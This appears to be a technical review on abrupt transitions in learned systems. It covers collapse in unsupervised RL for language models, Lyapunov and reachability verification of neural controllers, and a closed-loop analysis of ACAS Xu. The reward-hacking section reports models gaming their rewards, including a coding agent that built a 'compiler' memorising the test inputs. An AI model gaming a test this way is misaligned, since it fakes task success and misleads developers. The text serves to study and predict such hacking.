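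A language model can learn without known correct answers if it answers each problem several times and training rewards the answers that match the majority. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, this way for 600 updates on sets of 32 to 16,384 mathematics problems. Training remained stable with 128 problems or fewer. With 512 or more, the model collapsed, meaning that its answers agreed with each other more and more while their accuracy fell. In three repetitions, it collapsed every time with 512 problems and never with 32. On the full set of about 17,000 problems, even the most stable settings only delayed the collapse to around 1,000 updates.

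Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for this critical number. In the model, each of N problems has two possible answers, and the system gives the first with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The preference z has two parts,

z = u + c·v,

where u belongs to one problem, v is common to all of them, and c is the strength of the coupling. In a language model, v could be a bias toward short answers or toward a particular number. With three votes per problem, an update pushes z on average by an amount proportional to

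F(z) = p·(1 − p)·(2p − 1).

This push strengthens whichever answer is already ahead. Suppose half the problems prefer each answer with strength a, and all of them get a small shift w toward the same answer. While a is below 1.32, which corresponds to p between 0.21 and 0.79, the push F is stronger on the problems that already prefer that answer than on the others, so w grows. When a is above 1.32, w shrinks.

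The number of problems matters because each u receives only 1/N of the updates while v receives all of them. More problems therefore take longer to decide, which gives the shift more time to grow. By the time a reaches 1.32, w has grown by a factor of

(0.096/F(a))^(c²·N),

where 0.096 is the largest value of F. For c = 0.1 and a = 0.5, that is about 2 for 128 problems, 14 for 512 and 37,000 for 2,048. In Ding's simulations, collapse became likely once the logarithm of this factor exceeded about 2.6. The corresponding formula is

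N_c ≈ 2.6/(c²·ln(0.096/F(a))),

which gives about 510 problems in this example, compared with 536 in the simulation. Across different couplings and initial preferences, the simulated thresholds ranged from 60 to 8,740. The similarity between 536 and the range that He and colleagues found is no evidence for the theory, because c = 0.1 was a choice and nobody has measured c in a language model.

Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compare two sums of three digits. It never collapsed when its design ruled out a common shift, and adding a strong common bias made nearly every run collapse. These results are good evidence for the mechanism. Predictions from the initial network ranked the risk of different runs fairly well, but they identified the more likely outcome in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network that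 should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. In some of the networks, the couplings changed during training, which the theory does not allow for.

In real language models, the critical number was therefore observed first and explained by theory afterward. He et al. use the timing of collapse to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary training with known answers. They count the updates until fewer than 1% of the self-assigned rewards are correct. Across seven models, later collapse was associated with larger gains from ordinary training, and measuring it took less than a fifth of the computation.

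### Sharp falls in true reward

Jumps can also appear when engineers train increasingly large networks on the same task. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, gave agents nine rewards that only approximated what the designer wanted. In five cases, more capable agents scored lower on the true reward, and in four of these the score dropped sharply.

In one of Pan and colleagues' four examples, an agent controls cars that join a highway. The designer wants short travel times but rewards high average speed. Smaller networks let the cars merge, which slows traffic slightly. Larger networks stop the cars on the ramp. Those cars never arrive, but the many cars already on the highway drive faster. Pan and colleagues found "little prior warning" of such changes and concluded that extrapolating visible trends would miss some of them. They recorded the jumps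 after training and did not calculate a threshold. Each point in their comparison is a separately trained network, so the results do not show one controller crossing a threshold.

Later work on language models that write code does not show exploitation simply rising with capability. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents a visible set of tests and checked the finished programs with hidden ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two scores, though never zero. The gap also grew with task size, by about 27 percentage points per tenfold increase in code among the worst tenth of runs. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. But the gap also includes failures to make the parts of a program work together, so weaker models may have larger gaps without exploiting anything.

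The availability of reward for solving tasks properly also seems to matter. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that had switched to doing so but later returned to reward hacking, or collecting reward without doing the intended task. It reports that limiting how many correct solutions counted in each update made two small models return to hacking sooner, and that easier tasks kept one of them from returning at all.

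The best advance prediction so far comes from Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*. They define the onset of hacking as the first update at which at least half of a model's attempts exploit a loophole. For each training problem, their simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and anything else. It draws attempts from these probabilities and updates the probabilities using rules learned from earlier training runs. After fitting the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they predicted the onset for eight untried training setups of a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five actual runs of each setup.

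The initial rate of hacking did not determine when hacking took off, perhaps because the growth rate matters more. Suppose 0.1% of attempts are hacks and the odds of a hack grow by 10% per update. Hacking stays below 10% of attempts for 49 updates and passes 50% at update 73, which looks like a jump even though there is no bifurcation. Starting with a tenth as many hacks would delay this rise by only 24 updates, while halving the growth rate would roughly double the wait.

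Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose the order of training problems, and new training runs confirmed that this order delayed the onset of the hack by 96.6%. All of these tests used programming problems with two known loopholes, and the problems came from the same pool as those in the earlier runs. The method needs examples of a hack, so it cannot predict the onset of one that nobody has detected yet.

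## Can a neural network controller be proved stable?

A controller can pass thousands of test runs and still fail from a starting state that nobody tried. A Lyapunov function can rule this out within a region by proving convergence from every starting state in it. Researchers have computed such proofs for neural network controllers on small simulated machines, taking from a few seconds to about a day for each. All the proofs below apply to equations or simulators, not physical machines.

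### Lyapunov's conditions

Let the closed loop be x → f(x), with an equilibrium at zero. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to every state in a region X so that

V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x in X, and V(f(x)) < V(x) for every x in X except zero.

V works like an energy that the loop loses at every step. These conditions still allow a state to step out of X to where nobody has checked V. The certified region is therefore a level set, all states where V is below some value c, with c chosen so that motions cannot leave the set. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, surround X with a margin wide enough to contain every state outside X that the loop can reach from X in one step. They then choose c below the smallest value of V in the margin. A state in the level set cannot step into the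 margin, because V would have to rise, so it stays in the level set and V keeps falling.

V also converges to zero. If V and f are continuous, then for any positive e below c, V drops by at least some fixed positive amount at each step while it is between e and c. V therefore falls below every such e after finitely many steps, so the state converges to zero.

For the tanh loop, V(x) = x² is enough, because every step from inside the basin brings the state closer to zero. With a = 2.0 and k = 1.5, the level set x² < 1.66 is the interval from −1.29 to 1.29, so the certified region is the whole basin.

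This rarely happens with more state variables, because the basin can have almost any shape while the level sets of a given V have a fixed one. For example, several independent copies of the tanh loop have a cube as their joint basin, but if V is the sum of squares, its level sets are balls. The largest ball that fits fills 79% of the cube for two copies, 8% for six and 0.25% for ten. Using the largest |x| among the copies as V would recover the whole cube, but for a real machine nobody knows the right shape in advance.

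A poor choice of V can also fail to certify any region, even when the system is stable. The map x → 0.5x + 2y, y → 0.5y converges to zero from every starting state, but x² + y² rises from 1 to 4.25 in one step from the point (0, 1). Because the map is linear, the same happens arbitrarily close to zero, so x² + y² can't certify any region around it. The function x² + 16y² does prove stability, because it falls from every nonzero state, including from 16 to 8 in the step from (0, 1).

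### Training a controller together with its proof

In 2019, Chang, Roohi and Gao used a second neural network to generate candidates for V and trained it together with the controller. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) credits them with popularizing this approach, called neural Lyapunov control. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use a recent version of it.

They first train the controller to imitate a linear one that standard theory provides for small deviations, because joint training from random weights often fails. Next they train V for that controller, and then both networks together. For each sampled state x, the training penalty is

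max(0, V(f(x)) − V(x) + δ),

which is zero only if V falls by at least δ. Random samples miss small pockets where V rises, so every ten passes a gradient search starts from random states and moves uphill on V(f(x)) − V(x). The violations it finds join the training data.

After training, a verifier checks the whole region. If it finds a state where V does not fall, that counterexample is added to the training data and training resumes. The loop stops when the verifier proves that no counterexample exists. On a simulated pendulum, this took 5.4 rounds on average when V was an ordinary network.

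The design of the networks can guarantee some of the conditions. Subtracting a network's output at zero makes V(0) = 0 exactly, and the same subtraction makes the controller's output correct at the equilibrium. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, point out that the 2019 method did not do this for the controller. As a result, the target state was not quite an equilibrium, which made the convergence guarantee unsound.

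Positivity can come from the design too. Ledesma Martin and Pauli test the form

V(x) = ½·|G(x) − G(0)|²,

where G is a network that stretches every distance by a factor between μ and ν. V then lies between ½μ²|x|² and ½ν²|x|², so only the decrease remains to be checked. With this form, the pendulum needed a single round in all five runs.

### How the verifiers work

A verifier has to cover infinitely many states with finitely many calculations. The satisfiability solver dReal does this by dividing the region into boxes and enclosing each quantity in an interval. For the tanh loop with a = 2.0 and k = 1.5, the next state is 2x − 1.5·tanh(x), which lies between 0.307 and 0.394 when x is between 0.5 and 0.6. Interval arithmetic puts 2x between 1 and 1.2 and 1.5·tanh(x) between 0.693 and 0.806, then subtracts them as if they were unrelated, which gives a wider interval from 0.194 to 0.507. Since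 0.507 is more than 0.5, the smallest x in the box, the solver cannot exclude that V rises. It then halves the box and gets upper bounds of 0.407 and 0.449, which are low enough to rule out a rise in V in both halves.

dReal accepts sines, tanh and most other functions, but it makes little use of a network's structure. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, note that methods based on such solvers had produced only simple controllers.

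Mixed-integer programming represents ReLU networks exactly. Suppose a unit's input y can range from l < 0 to u > 0. The program introduces a switch b, which is 0 or 1, and an auxiliary variable s, and describes the output z by

y = z − s, 0 ≤ z ≤ u·b, 0 ≤ s ≤ −l·(1 − b).

If b = 1, then s = 0 and z = y. If b = 0, then z = 0. A solver can maximize V(f(x)) − V(x) over all states and switch settings, and a negative maximum proves that V decreases. The machine's equations must also be piecewise linear, so Dai and colleagues (2021) approximated them. Ledesma Martin and Pauli instead enclose the original equations between two linear functions in each cell of the region, following a method from Wu and colleagues (2023), so their proofs hold for the original equations.

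Bound propagation encloses every nonlinear unit between two straight lines and carries these lines through the network. On the box from 0.5 to 0.6, it bounds tanh(x) between two lines in x, so the x terms from 2x and 1.5·tanh(x) partly cancel. The next state then lies between 0.305 and 0.394, and the box passes without a split. If the bounds are still too loose, the program splits the box, which is called branch-and-bound. The verifier α,β-CROWN does this for many boxes in parallel on a graphics processor.

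All three methods have trouble near the equilibrium, where V and its change both approach zero and no bound with a small error can separate them. Verifiers therefore exclude a small region around it, and stability inside that region has to be shown from the multipliers, which takes a one-line calculation for the tanh loop. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, compute a radius within which the linear terms dominate and require the excluded region to fit inside it. For a pendulum, the region's radius was 0.05, within the limit of 0.21. However, they estimate the curvature of the dynamics from samples, so this step is not quite a proof. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, add a quadratic term to V, chosen so that V is certain to decrease near the equilibrium.

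### How large the certified regions are

Early methods required V to fall throughout a box and then took the largest level set inside it. Yang and colleagues check only the states in the box where V is below ρ. For each of these, their verifier has to show that V falls by a fixed percentage and that the next state is still in the box. These states make up the certified region, so it can extend to the edges of the box. In their example, a loop shrinks two variables by 10% per step within a square. The old method certifies the inscribed circle, and the new one certifies the whole square, which is 27% larger.

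They were also the first to certify neural controllers that receive only part of the state, on a pendulum and a planar quadrotor. A second network estimates the missing variables, and the proof must also cover the estimation error, which doubles the number of variables.

Li and colleagues enlarged the regions further by changing which states the training uses. They rely on a theorem by Zubov about a function W that is 0 at the equilibrium, stays below 1 inside the basin and approaches 1 at its edge. One example is

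W(x) = tanh(α·∫|x(t)|ᵖ dt),

where the integral runs along the whole motion from x. Motions that never settle have an infinite integral and therefore W = 1. In the first stage, training draws states both from inside the current estimate of the basin and from places where W is close to 1. It also expands the training box to include every place that converging motions pass through. The second stage is ordinary counterexample training.

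The table compares average volumes with the best of three earlier methods, including Yang and colleagues' method and the one from *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024).

| Simulated system | State variables | Best earlier volume | Two-stage volume | Strongest check of the new region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | proof, 3.6 seconds |
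| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | proof, 21 hours |
| Planar take-off aircraft | 6 | 50 | 19,100 | search for counterexamples |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million | search for counterexamples |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | none | 1.2 billion | a million sampled runs |

Li and colleagues summarize the gains in volume as 5 to 150,000 times, but on three of their six two-dimensional tasks the gain was only 2.3 to 3.8 times. The largest factors can mislead because volume multiplies across dimensions. A region with 150,000 times the volume in six dimensions is about 7 times wider in each direction. For the cart-pole, the earlier volume comes from the only one of five training runs that succeeded.

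The 150,000-fold gain comes without a proof of convergence. For the planar quadrotor, α,β-CROWN took 58 hours to prove only that motions starting in a certain level set never leave it. One reason is that Li and colleagues work in continuous time, where the verifier has to bound the product of V's slope and the state's velocity, and bounds on products are loose. Yang and colleagues' proofs are for discrete-time models.

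α,β-CROWN was 30 to 10,000 times faster than dReal on the systems where both verifiers finished. It took about 4 seconds on each two-dimensional system, while dReal took between 2 minutes and 11 hours. On the cart-pole, dReal returned no answer.

Sampled runs establish much less than a search for counterexamples, as an experiment in the same study shows. Li and colleagues stopped after the first stage on the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor. All the resulting controllers passed the test with sampled runs, but none passed the search for counterexamples.

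### Exact certification and structured functions

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) makes more use of the structure of V. If V is a ReLU network, it is made of linear pieces, and *Hyperlyve* lists them all. The lowest value of V within a piece is at a corner, so checking the corners proves positivity. The slope of V is constant within a piece, so the verifier only needs to bound the machine's velocity in the direction of that slope, using the exact equations of motion, instead of bounding V and the dynamics together.

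The next table lists the time in seconds to train and verify V. The pendulum and the two-joint robot arm have neural controllers trained beforehand, and the other two systems have no controller. Fossil and LyZNet are tools that use dReal.

| System | State variables | Fossil | LyZNet | Li and colleagues | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 703 | 318 | 595 | 11 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | over 1 hour | 251 | 425 | 43 |
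| Robot arm | 4 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | failed | 3,194 |
| Epidemic model | 10 | over 1 hour | not tried | not tried | 77 |

The arm is the hardest case that has a neural controller. Its controller has four layers of 64 units, and its V has three layers of 14 units and 3,010 linear pieces. Hyperlyve checked the finished V in 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN did not finish within an hour. Functions that are almost valid are also hard to reject. Late in the arm's training, α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes to find the one remaining counterexample, and Hyperlyve took 13 seconds. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that the problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

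Hyperlyve proves that V falls throughout a given box, and its developers count the whole box as certified. That claim is too broad, because trajectories can leave the box. In one of their test systems, x₁ changes at the rate −x₁ + x₁x₂ and x₂ at the rate −x₂, and the box extends from −10 to 10 in both variables. From the corner (10, 10), x₁ rises to about 8,100 before it returns. The proof doesn't cover behavior outside the box, so it certifies only regions bounded by level sets of V that fit inside the box.

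Ledesma Martin and Pauli's results suggest that a more flexible V is not always better. After training, they extend the certified region by verifying one ring after another around the original box until a ring fails. On the pendulum, the form built from G certified an average area of 821, compared with 324 for a plain quadratic V. On a task where a vehicle follows a circular path, the quadratic certified the larger area, 56 compared with 24. Even for the form built from G, tight limits on the stretching worked best. The pendulum's area was 1,511 when ν was twice μ and 232 when ν was 32 times μ, although each figure comes from a single run. Both networks were small, with 177 parameters in the controller and 342 in V.

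### Does a certificate rule out abrupt change?

A stability certificate holds for one model at one parameter value. In the tanh loop, the certificate for a = 2.0 covers many states that diverge at a = 2.4.

The size of the certified region also does not show how close the next bifurcation is. As the gain k rises, the interval that x² certifies is widest just before the two-step oscillation starts.

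To cover a range of parameters, the designer can require a single V to fall for every value in the range. In the tanh loop with k = 1.5, the largest a is the worst case. If a can be anywhere from 1.8 to 2.2, the certified half-width is 0.89, so a machine with a = 2.0 has a certified region almost a third narrower than if its a were known exactly. If the range extends to 2.4, the half-width is 0.47, and there is no certified region for any range that includes 2.5.

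In return, because this single V decreases at every step for every value of a in the range, the certificate also holds while a changes within that range, however fast. As long as the equilibrium stays in place, this rules out tipping from the certified region, whether caused by a bifurcation or by how fast a changes. A separate V for each value of a would give larger certified regions, but it would guarantee convergence only while a stays fixed, and the verifier would have to search over a as an extra dimension.

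Disturbances weaken the guarantee in another way. If something pushes the tanh loop by up to r at each step, zero is no longer an equilibrium, and one can only prove that the state ends up near it. V = x² still falls wherever

k·tanh(|x|) − (a − 1)·|x| > r.

At a = 2.0 and r = 0.1, the condition holds for |x| between 0.21 and 1.10, so every motion that starts within 1.10 of zero ends up within 0.21 of it and stays there. Above r ≈ 0.21, the condition fails for every x. This is the same limit as for a moving balance point, so the certificate covers that kind of tipping too. Normally distributed noise has no largest value, so no certificate of this type can cover it.

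A stability proof can treat errors in the model as disturbances. Zhou and colleagues (2022) certified controllers for a learned model of the machine and used a bound on the model's error to extend the guarantee to the real dynamics. Without such a bound, the guarantee covers only the model. For example, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) has a stability benchmark in which a small ReLU network replaces the equations of a planar quadrotor.

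The simulator's time step also matters. Ledesma Martin and Pauli certify their pendulum controllers for a simulation with 0.05-second steps. A proof for that simulation would not rule out a motion that appears only with finer steps, like the endless pendulum rotation that was absent from Cyranka and colleagues' training simulator.

Hu and colleagues do not assume a known model. They assume that the machine's velocity is a weighted sum of known functions, such as sin(x), and that the measurements of velocity contain bounded noise. Many sets of weights are then consistent with the data, and one V has to work for all of them. Their condition is

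2·∇V·v + α·|Δᵀ∇V|² + |q|²/α < 0.

Here ∇V is the slope of V and v is the velocity according to the fitted model. The matrix Δ bounds the total noise, q measures how strongly that noise affects the predicted velocity at a given state, and α is any positive number. The last two terms together limit how much the noise can add to the rate of change of V, because 2bc never exceeds αb² + c²/α. Under the fitted model, V has to decrease faster than the sum of these two terms.

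With 50 noisy measurements of a simulated pendulum, dReal confirmed this condition outside the hole. More data made the task harder, because the assumed bound on the total noise grows with the number of measurements. Hu and colleagues could certify the pendulum with up to 1,000 measurements. The certificate covers every constant set of weights that fits the data, but it doesn't cover bearing wear that occurs after the measurements.

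### Why a failed search proves nothing

Every equilibrium that attracts all nearby states has a Lyapunov function, but a search can miss it, for example because the form of V is unsuitable, as x² + y² was for the linear map above. The system with the long excursion to 8,100 converges from every starting state, and the function ln(1 + x₁²) + x₂² proves it, but Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo showed in 2011 that no polynomial can prove it for the whole plane. On the box from −10 to 10, Fossil still found a valid polynomial in 12 seconds. When Yarbrough and colleagues made the box ten times as wide in x₁, Fossil ran for an hour without success, while Hyperlyve took 19 seconds. The system's stability had not changed.

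Training may also fail by chance, as it did in four of five runs of an earlier method on the cart-pole. The verifier's bounds may be too loose to complete a proof in the time available. A genuine counterexample shows that this V rises at one state, but the controller may still work there.

The search for a certificate can also fail when the change in behavior is harmless. When k passes 2.2 in the tanh loop, zero no longer has a Lyapunov function, but the state only starts to oscillate slightly. To show that a controller fails, one needs a motion that stays away from the target, such as the pendulum's endless rotation. If one finds neither a certificate nor such a motion, it remains unknown whether the controller is stable.

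## Can one prove that a controlled system never reaches a dangerous state?

Someone who finds neither a Lyapunov function nor a bad motion may still be able to prove a weaker claim, such as that the machine will not enter a dangerous state in the next ten seconds. Reachability analysis proves such claims by computing reachable sets, each of which contains all states that the closed loop can be in at a given time from a given set of starting states. The method also suits tasks in which the machine has no equilibrium to converge to, such as flying past another aircraft.

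### Pushing a set forward

A forward analysis first encloses the starting states in a simple shape. The program passes this shape through the network to bound the controller's actions, then passes the states and actions through the machine's equations to bound the states at the next control step. It encloses the result in a shape of the same kind and repeats. If the machine moves in continuous time, the program must also enclose the states between control steps.

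The enclosures contain every state the system can reach in the time covered, and may also contain states it can't reach. If no enclosure contains a dangerous state, the system is safe for that time. If one does, the system may still be unable to reach that state. The program can then look for a real violation by simulation, or split the starting set into smaller pieces and try again.

The simplest shape is a box, which has a lower and an upper limit for each variable. If the tanh loop with a = 2.0 and k = 1.5 starts between −0.5 and 0.5, its next state lies within ±0.31. Interval arithmetic again treats the plant's growth and the controller's push as unrelated, so it gives bounds of ±1.69, beyond the edge of the basin at 1.29.

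### The wrapping effect

Boxes also lose the relations between state variables. For example, suppose a loop rotates every state by 45° around the origin at each step, and the states initially fill a square with sides of length 1, aligned with the axes. After one step the square stands on a corner, so the smallest box around it has sides of length √2. The program then rotates this larger box, and the next box has sides of length 2. After ten steps the sides have length (√2)¹⁰ = 32, although the real square has turned by 450° and again fits exactly into a box with sides of length 1.

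This growth is called the wrapping effect, and it can prevent a proof of safety even when the system is stable. If the same loop also shrinks every state by 20% per step, its multipliers are a complex pair of magnitude 0.8 and all motions die out, but the boxes still grow by 13% per step.

### Shapes that keep more information

A zonotope is the set of all points

x = c + α₁·g₁ + … + αₘ·gₘ, with every α between −1 and 1.

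Here c is the center and the vectors g are called generators. A linear step multiplies c and the generators by a matrix, so rotating a square gives a rotated square of the same size.

In the tanh loop, the zonotope tracks how the action depends on the state, as bound propagation does. For x within ±0.5, tanh(x) differs from 0.924·x by at most 0.0141. The next state is therefore within 0.021 of 0.614·x, so it lies within ±0.33, close to the true ±0.31. The approximation error becomes a new generator, so the zonotope's description gets longer at every step until the program merges some of the generators.

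Star sets use the same formula but allow any linear inequalities on the α's, so a program can cut them along a plane. This suits ReLU networks. If a unit's input y ranges from −1 to 1, the program cuts the set at y = 0 and handles both parts exactly. A cut zonotope is usually no longer a zonotope, so a program that uses zonotopes has to replace the unit's output with a band, here 0.5·y + 0.25 ± 0.25. With exact cuts, however, the number of star sets can double with every unit whose input can have either sign.

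A Taylor model describes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval for the remaining error. For the tanh loop, it can use x − x³/3, which is within 0.004 of tanh(x) on this range. The resulting bound on the next state is ±0.32.

The table matches these shapes with verification programs, as Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe them.

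| Shape | Information it keeps | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Box | limits of each variable | immrax (along with other polytopes) |
| Zonotope | linear relations between variables | JuliaReach, for the network |
| Star set | linear relations and cuts | NNV |
| Taylor model | curved dependence on the starting state | JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach, for the plant |
| Polynomial zonotope | curved relations between variables | CORA |

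The program GoTube avoids the wrapping effect differently. According to *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024), it accumulates no enclosure errors from step to step, but its bounds hold only at a chosen level of statistical confidence.

### Working backward from the danger

Backward reachability starts from the dangerous states and computes which earlier states lead to them. With disturbances, it can compute either the states that might lead to danger or the states that certainly will. Suppose the tanh loop at a = 2.0 receives an unknown push of up to 0.1 at every step, and states above 1.5 are dangerous. A loop at 1.36 or higher may be in danger one step later, depending on the push, and a loop at 1.48 or higher will be in danger whatever the push is.

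A safety proof has to exclude every state that may lead to danger. In the example, these states begin at 1.36 one step before danger, 1.27 two steps before and 1.21 three steps before, and this limit approaches 1.10 as more steps are counted. The region that the Lyapunov function x² certifies for this disturbance also ends at 1.10.

The network makes this calculation hard because many different inputs can produce the same action. Hamilton–Jacobi methods compute backward sets on a grid over the whole state space, which requires too much computation as variables are added. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) avoids both inverting the network and using a grid. Its program uses a mixed-integer solver to find the smallest and largest value of each state variable among all states whose next state can be dangerous. These values define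 a box. The first box is larger than necessary because the bounds on the plant's equations have to hold throughout the operating region, so the program repeats the calculation within that box. For a rigid body with six state variables, these repetitions shrink the box's volume about 200-fold.

Proving that the system reaches a goal instead requires states that are certain to arrive there. The program generates a box of candidate states and runs a forward step to check that all of them land in the goal.

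FABRIC combines forward and backward analysis. For a safety proof over 50 steps, it might compute 47 steps forward from the initial states and three backward from the dangerous ones. The system is safe if the forward sets avoid the dangerous states and the last forward set also avoids all the backward sets. Enclosure errors compound with every step, so two shorter analyses can be tighter than one long one. The program also limits these errors by treating up to ten forward steps as a single problem, without computing a new box after each step.

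The table gives the times in seconds for the largest controller on each of three tasks. One forward-only run proves both properties, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each.

| Task | State variables | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, reaching the goal | FABRIC, avoiding danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating weight | 4 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Simple car | 4 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
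| Rigid body | 6 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

FABRIC is about seven times as fast for a single property of this car controller. For both properties together, it is 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast across the three car controllers that Akinwande and colleagues tested. On the rigid body, it takes twice as long as the forward analysis, mainly because checking the candidate boxes is slow in six dimensions. Combining the two directions therefore doesn't always make proofs faster.

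### Eight years of a verification contest

ARCH-COMP is an annual contest in which developers run their verification programs on shared problems. Its category for neural network controllers began in 2019 with the *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*. The organizers do not rank the programs. They have used the same 12 benchmarks since 2024, all simulated.

The next table combines the benchmark definitions from 2025 with the results from *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, July 2026). "3 × 64" means three hidden layers of 64 units. The computing times cover CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, but not the fourth participant, immrax, which solves a slightly different problem because it assumes that the controller acts continuously instead of at intervals.

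| Benchmark | State variables | Controller | Time covered | Result and computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s | proved, 0.5–3.2 s |
| Cart with rotating weight | 4 | 3 × 20 for two of three controllers | 5 or 20 s | all three proved, 0.1–66 s |
| Simple car | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s | proved, 7–11 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | not listed | 1 s | proved, 0.6–4.1 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | not listed | 0.4 or 1 s | one controller proved, 67–825 s; one violates its limits |
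| Airplane | 12 | 12 inputs, 6 outputs | 2 s | violation found, 2–7 s |
| Rigid-body attitude | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s | proved, 3–7 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | proved by CORA in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 min |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | both controllers proved, 2–412 s |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3 | nine networks, 5 × 20 | 10 s | depends on the starting descent rate, under 0.4 s |
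| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | unsolved |
| Cart-pole | 4 | not listed | 10 s | proved only for a smaller starting set, 227 s |

Many of the proofs take seconds, but they cover short times, small starting sets and networks with at most a thousand units. For the quadrotor, the starting set allows each position and velocity to vary by 0.4 in either direction. JuliaReach could prove the goal only after this variation was reduced to 0.004, which shrinks the set's volume in those six variables to a trillionth of the original.

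Cart-pole is hard to verify because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering 10 seconds has to pass through the network 500 times. CORA completed the proof after reducing the starting set to 40% of its original width in each of the four variables, or about 2.6% of its original volume.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of spacecraft docking to its nonlinear speed limit, which rises with the distance from the target. The starting set also leaves almost no margin. In its worst corner, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 where the limit is 0.403, so an enclosure that is 2% too wide exceeds the limit. JuliaReach completed a proof when the range of starting velocities was halved.

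How a controller was trained can affect verification time as much as its size does. The robot's two controllers have the same architecture, but one was trained on whole sets of inputs instead of single points. CORA verified that one in 2.3 seconds and the other in 412 seconds.

The assumption about timing can even change whether a system meets its requirement. The other programs prove that the single pendulum meets its requirement when the controller acts every 0.05 seconds. If the same controller acts continuously, as in immrax's model, the pendulum arrives too late from one corner of the starting set.

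Recent progress has mostly been in speed. JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes in 2025 to 14 minutes in 2026, but the set of solved problems hardly changed.

### A collision-avoidance system that causes near collisions

ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft to turn when another aircraft, called the intruder, comes too close. An early prototype stored its advice in a large table, which researchers compressed a thousandfold into 45 neural networks, each with six layers of 50 units. Once per second, one of these networks reads the distance, direction and relative heading of the intruder and the speeds of both aircraft. It then selects one of five outputs: no action, a weak turn (1.5° per second) left or right, or a strong turn (3° per second) left or right. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network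 is used.

These networks became a common test for verifiers, but most studies checked one output at a time, for example whether a network advises a turn when the intruder approaches head-on. Such checks do not prove that the aircraft stay apart. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed the closed loop. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favor the system.

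They worked backward from near collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. They divided these states into 1,267,200 star sets according to position, heading, speeds, last advice and whether the aircraft fly level. While an aircraft turns at a constant rate, its equations of motion are linear in position and velocity, so the program can multiply a star set by a matrix to get the exact set of states one second earlier.

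Bak and Tran changed the system slightly to avoid pushing sets backward through the networks. They rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the network, at first with cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5°. All states in a cell then receive the same advice, so the program runs the network only once for each cell that the earlier set touches. It keeps the cells where the output is the advice that led to the near collision, discards the others and goes back another second. If no states remain, this near collision cannot happen. If the program reaches states where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, and the system is therefore not yet active, it has found a complete path from normal flight to a near collision.

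The search usually found such a path in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the starting states with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still came within 500 feet of each other.

In one case, the aircraft flies at 114 feet per second and the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100. Without advice, they would pass about 4,300 feet apart. When they are about 54,500 feet apart, the system starts to advise right turns, which bring the aircraft back into the intruder's path. Less than a minute later they are 254 feet apart. Developers often judge such a system by whether it makes near collisions rarer, and a system can do well on this measure even if it causes some of them.

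Another case shows how an abrupt change can come from the way a network receives its inputs. The intruder's direction is an angle between −180° and 180°, so it jumps from one end of the range to the other when the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft. At that moment, a few seconds before the near collision, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran consider the jump in the angle a likely cause, although the physical motion is continuous.

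Random simulation finds such cases slowly. In level flight, 1.5 million random encounters contained 17 near collisions on average. When the aircraft also approached each other vertically, the average fell to 0.07, or about one near collision in 21 million encounters. The simulations also missed whole types of failure. Across 150 million level encounters, every near collision involved an intruder flying faster than 927 feet per second, but the backward search found one with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second.

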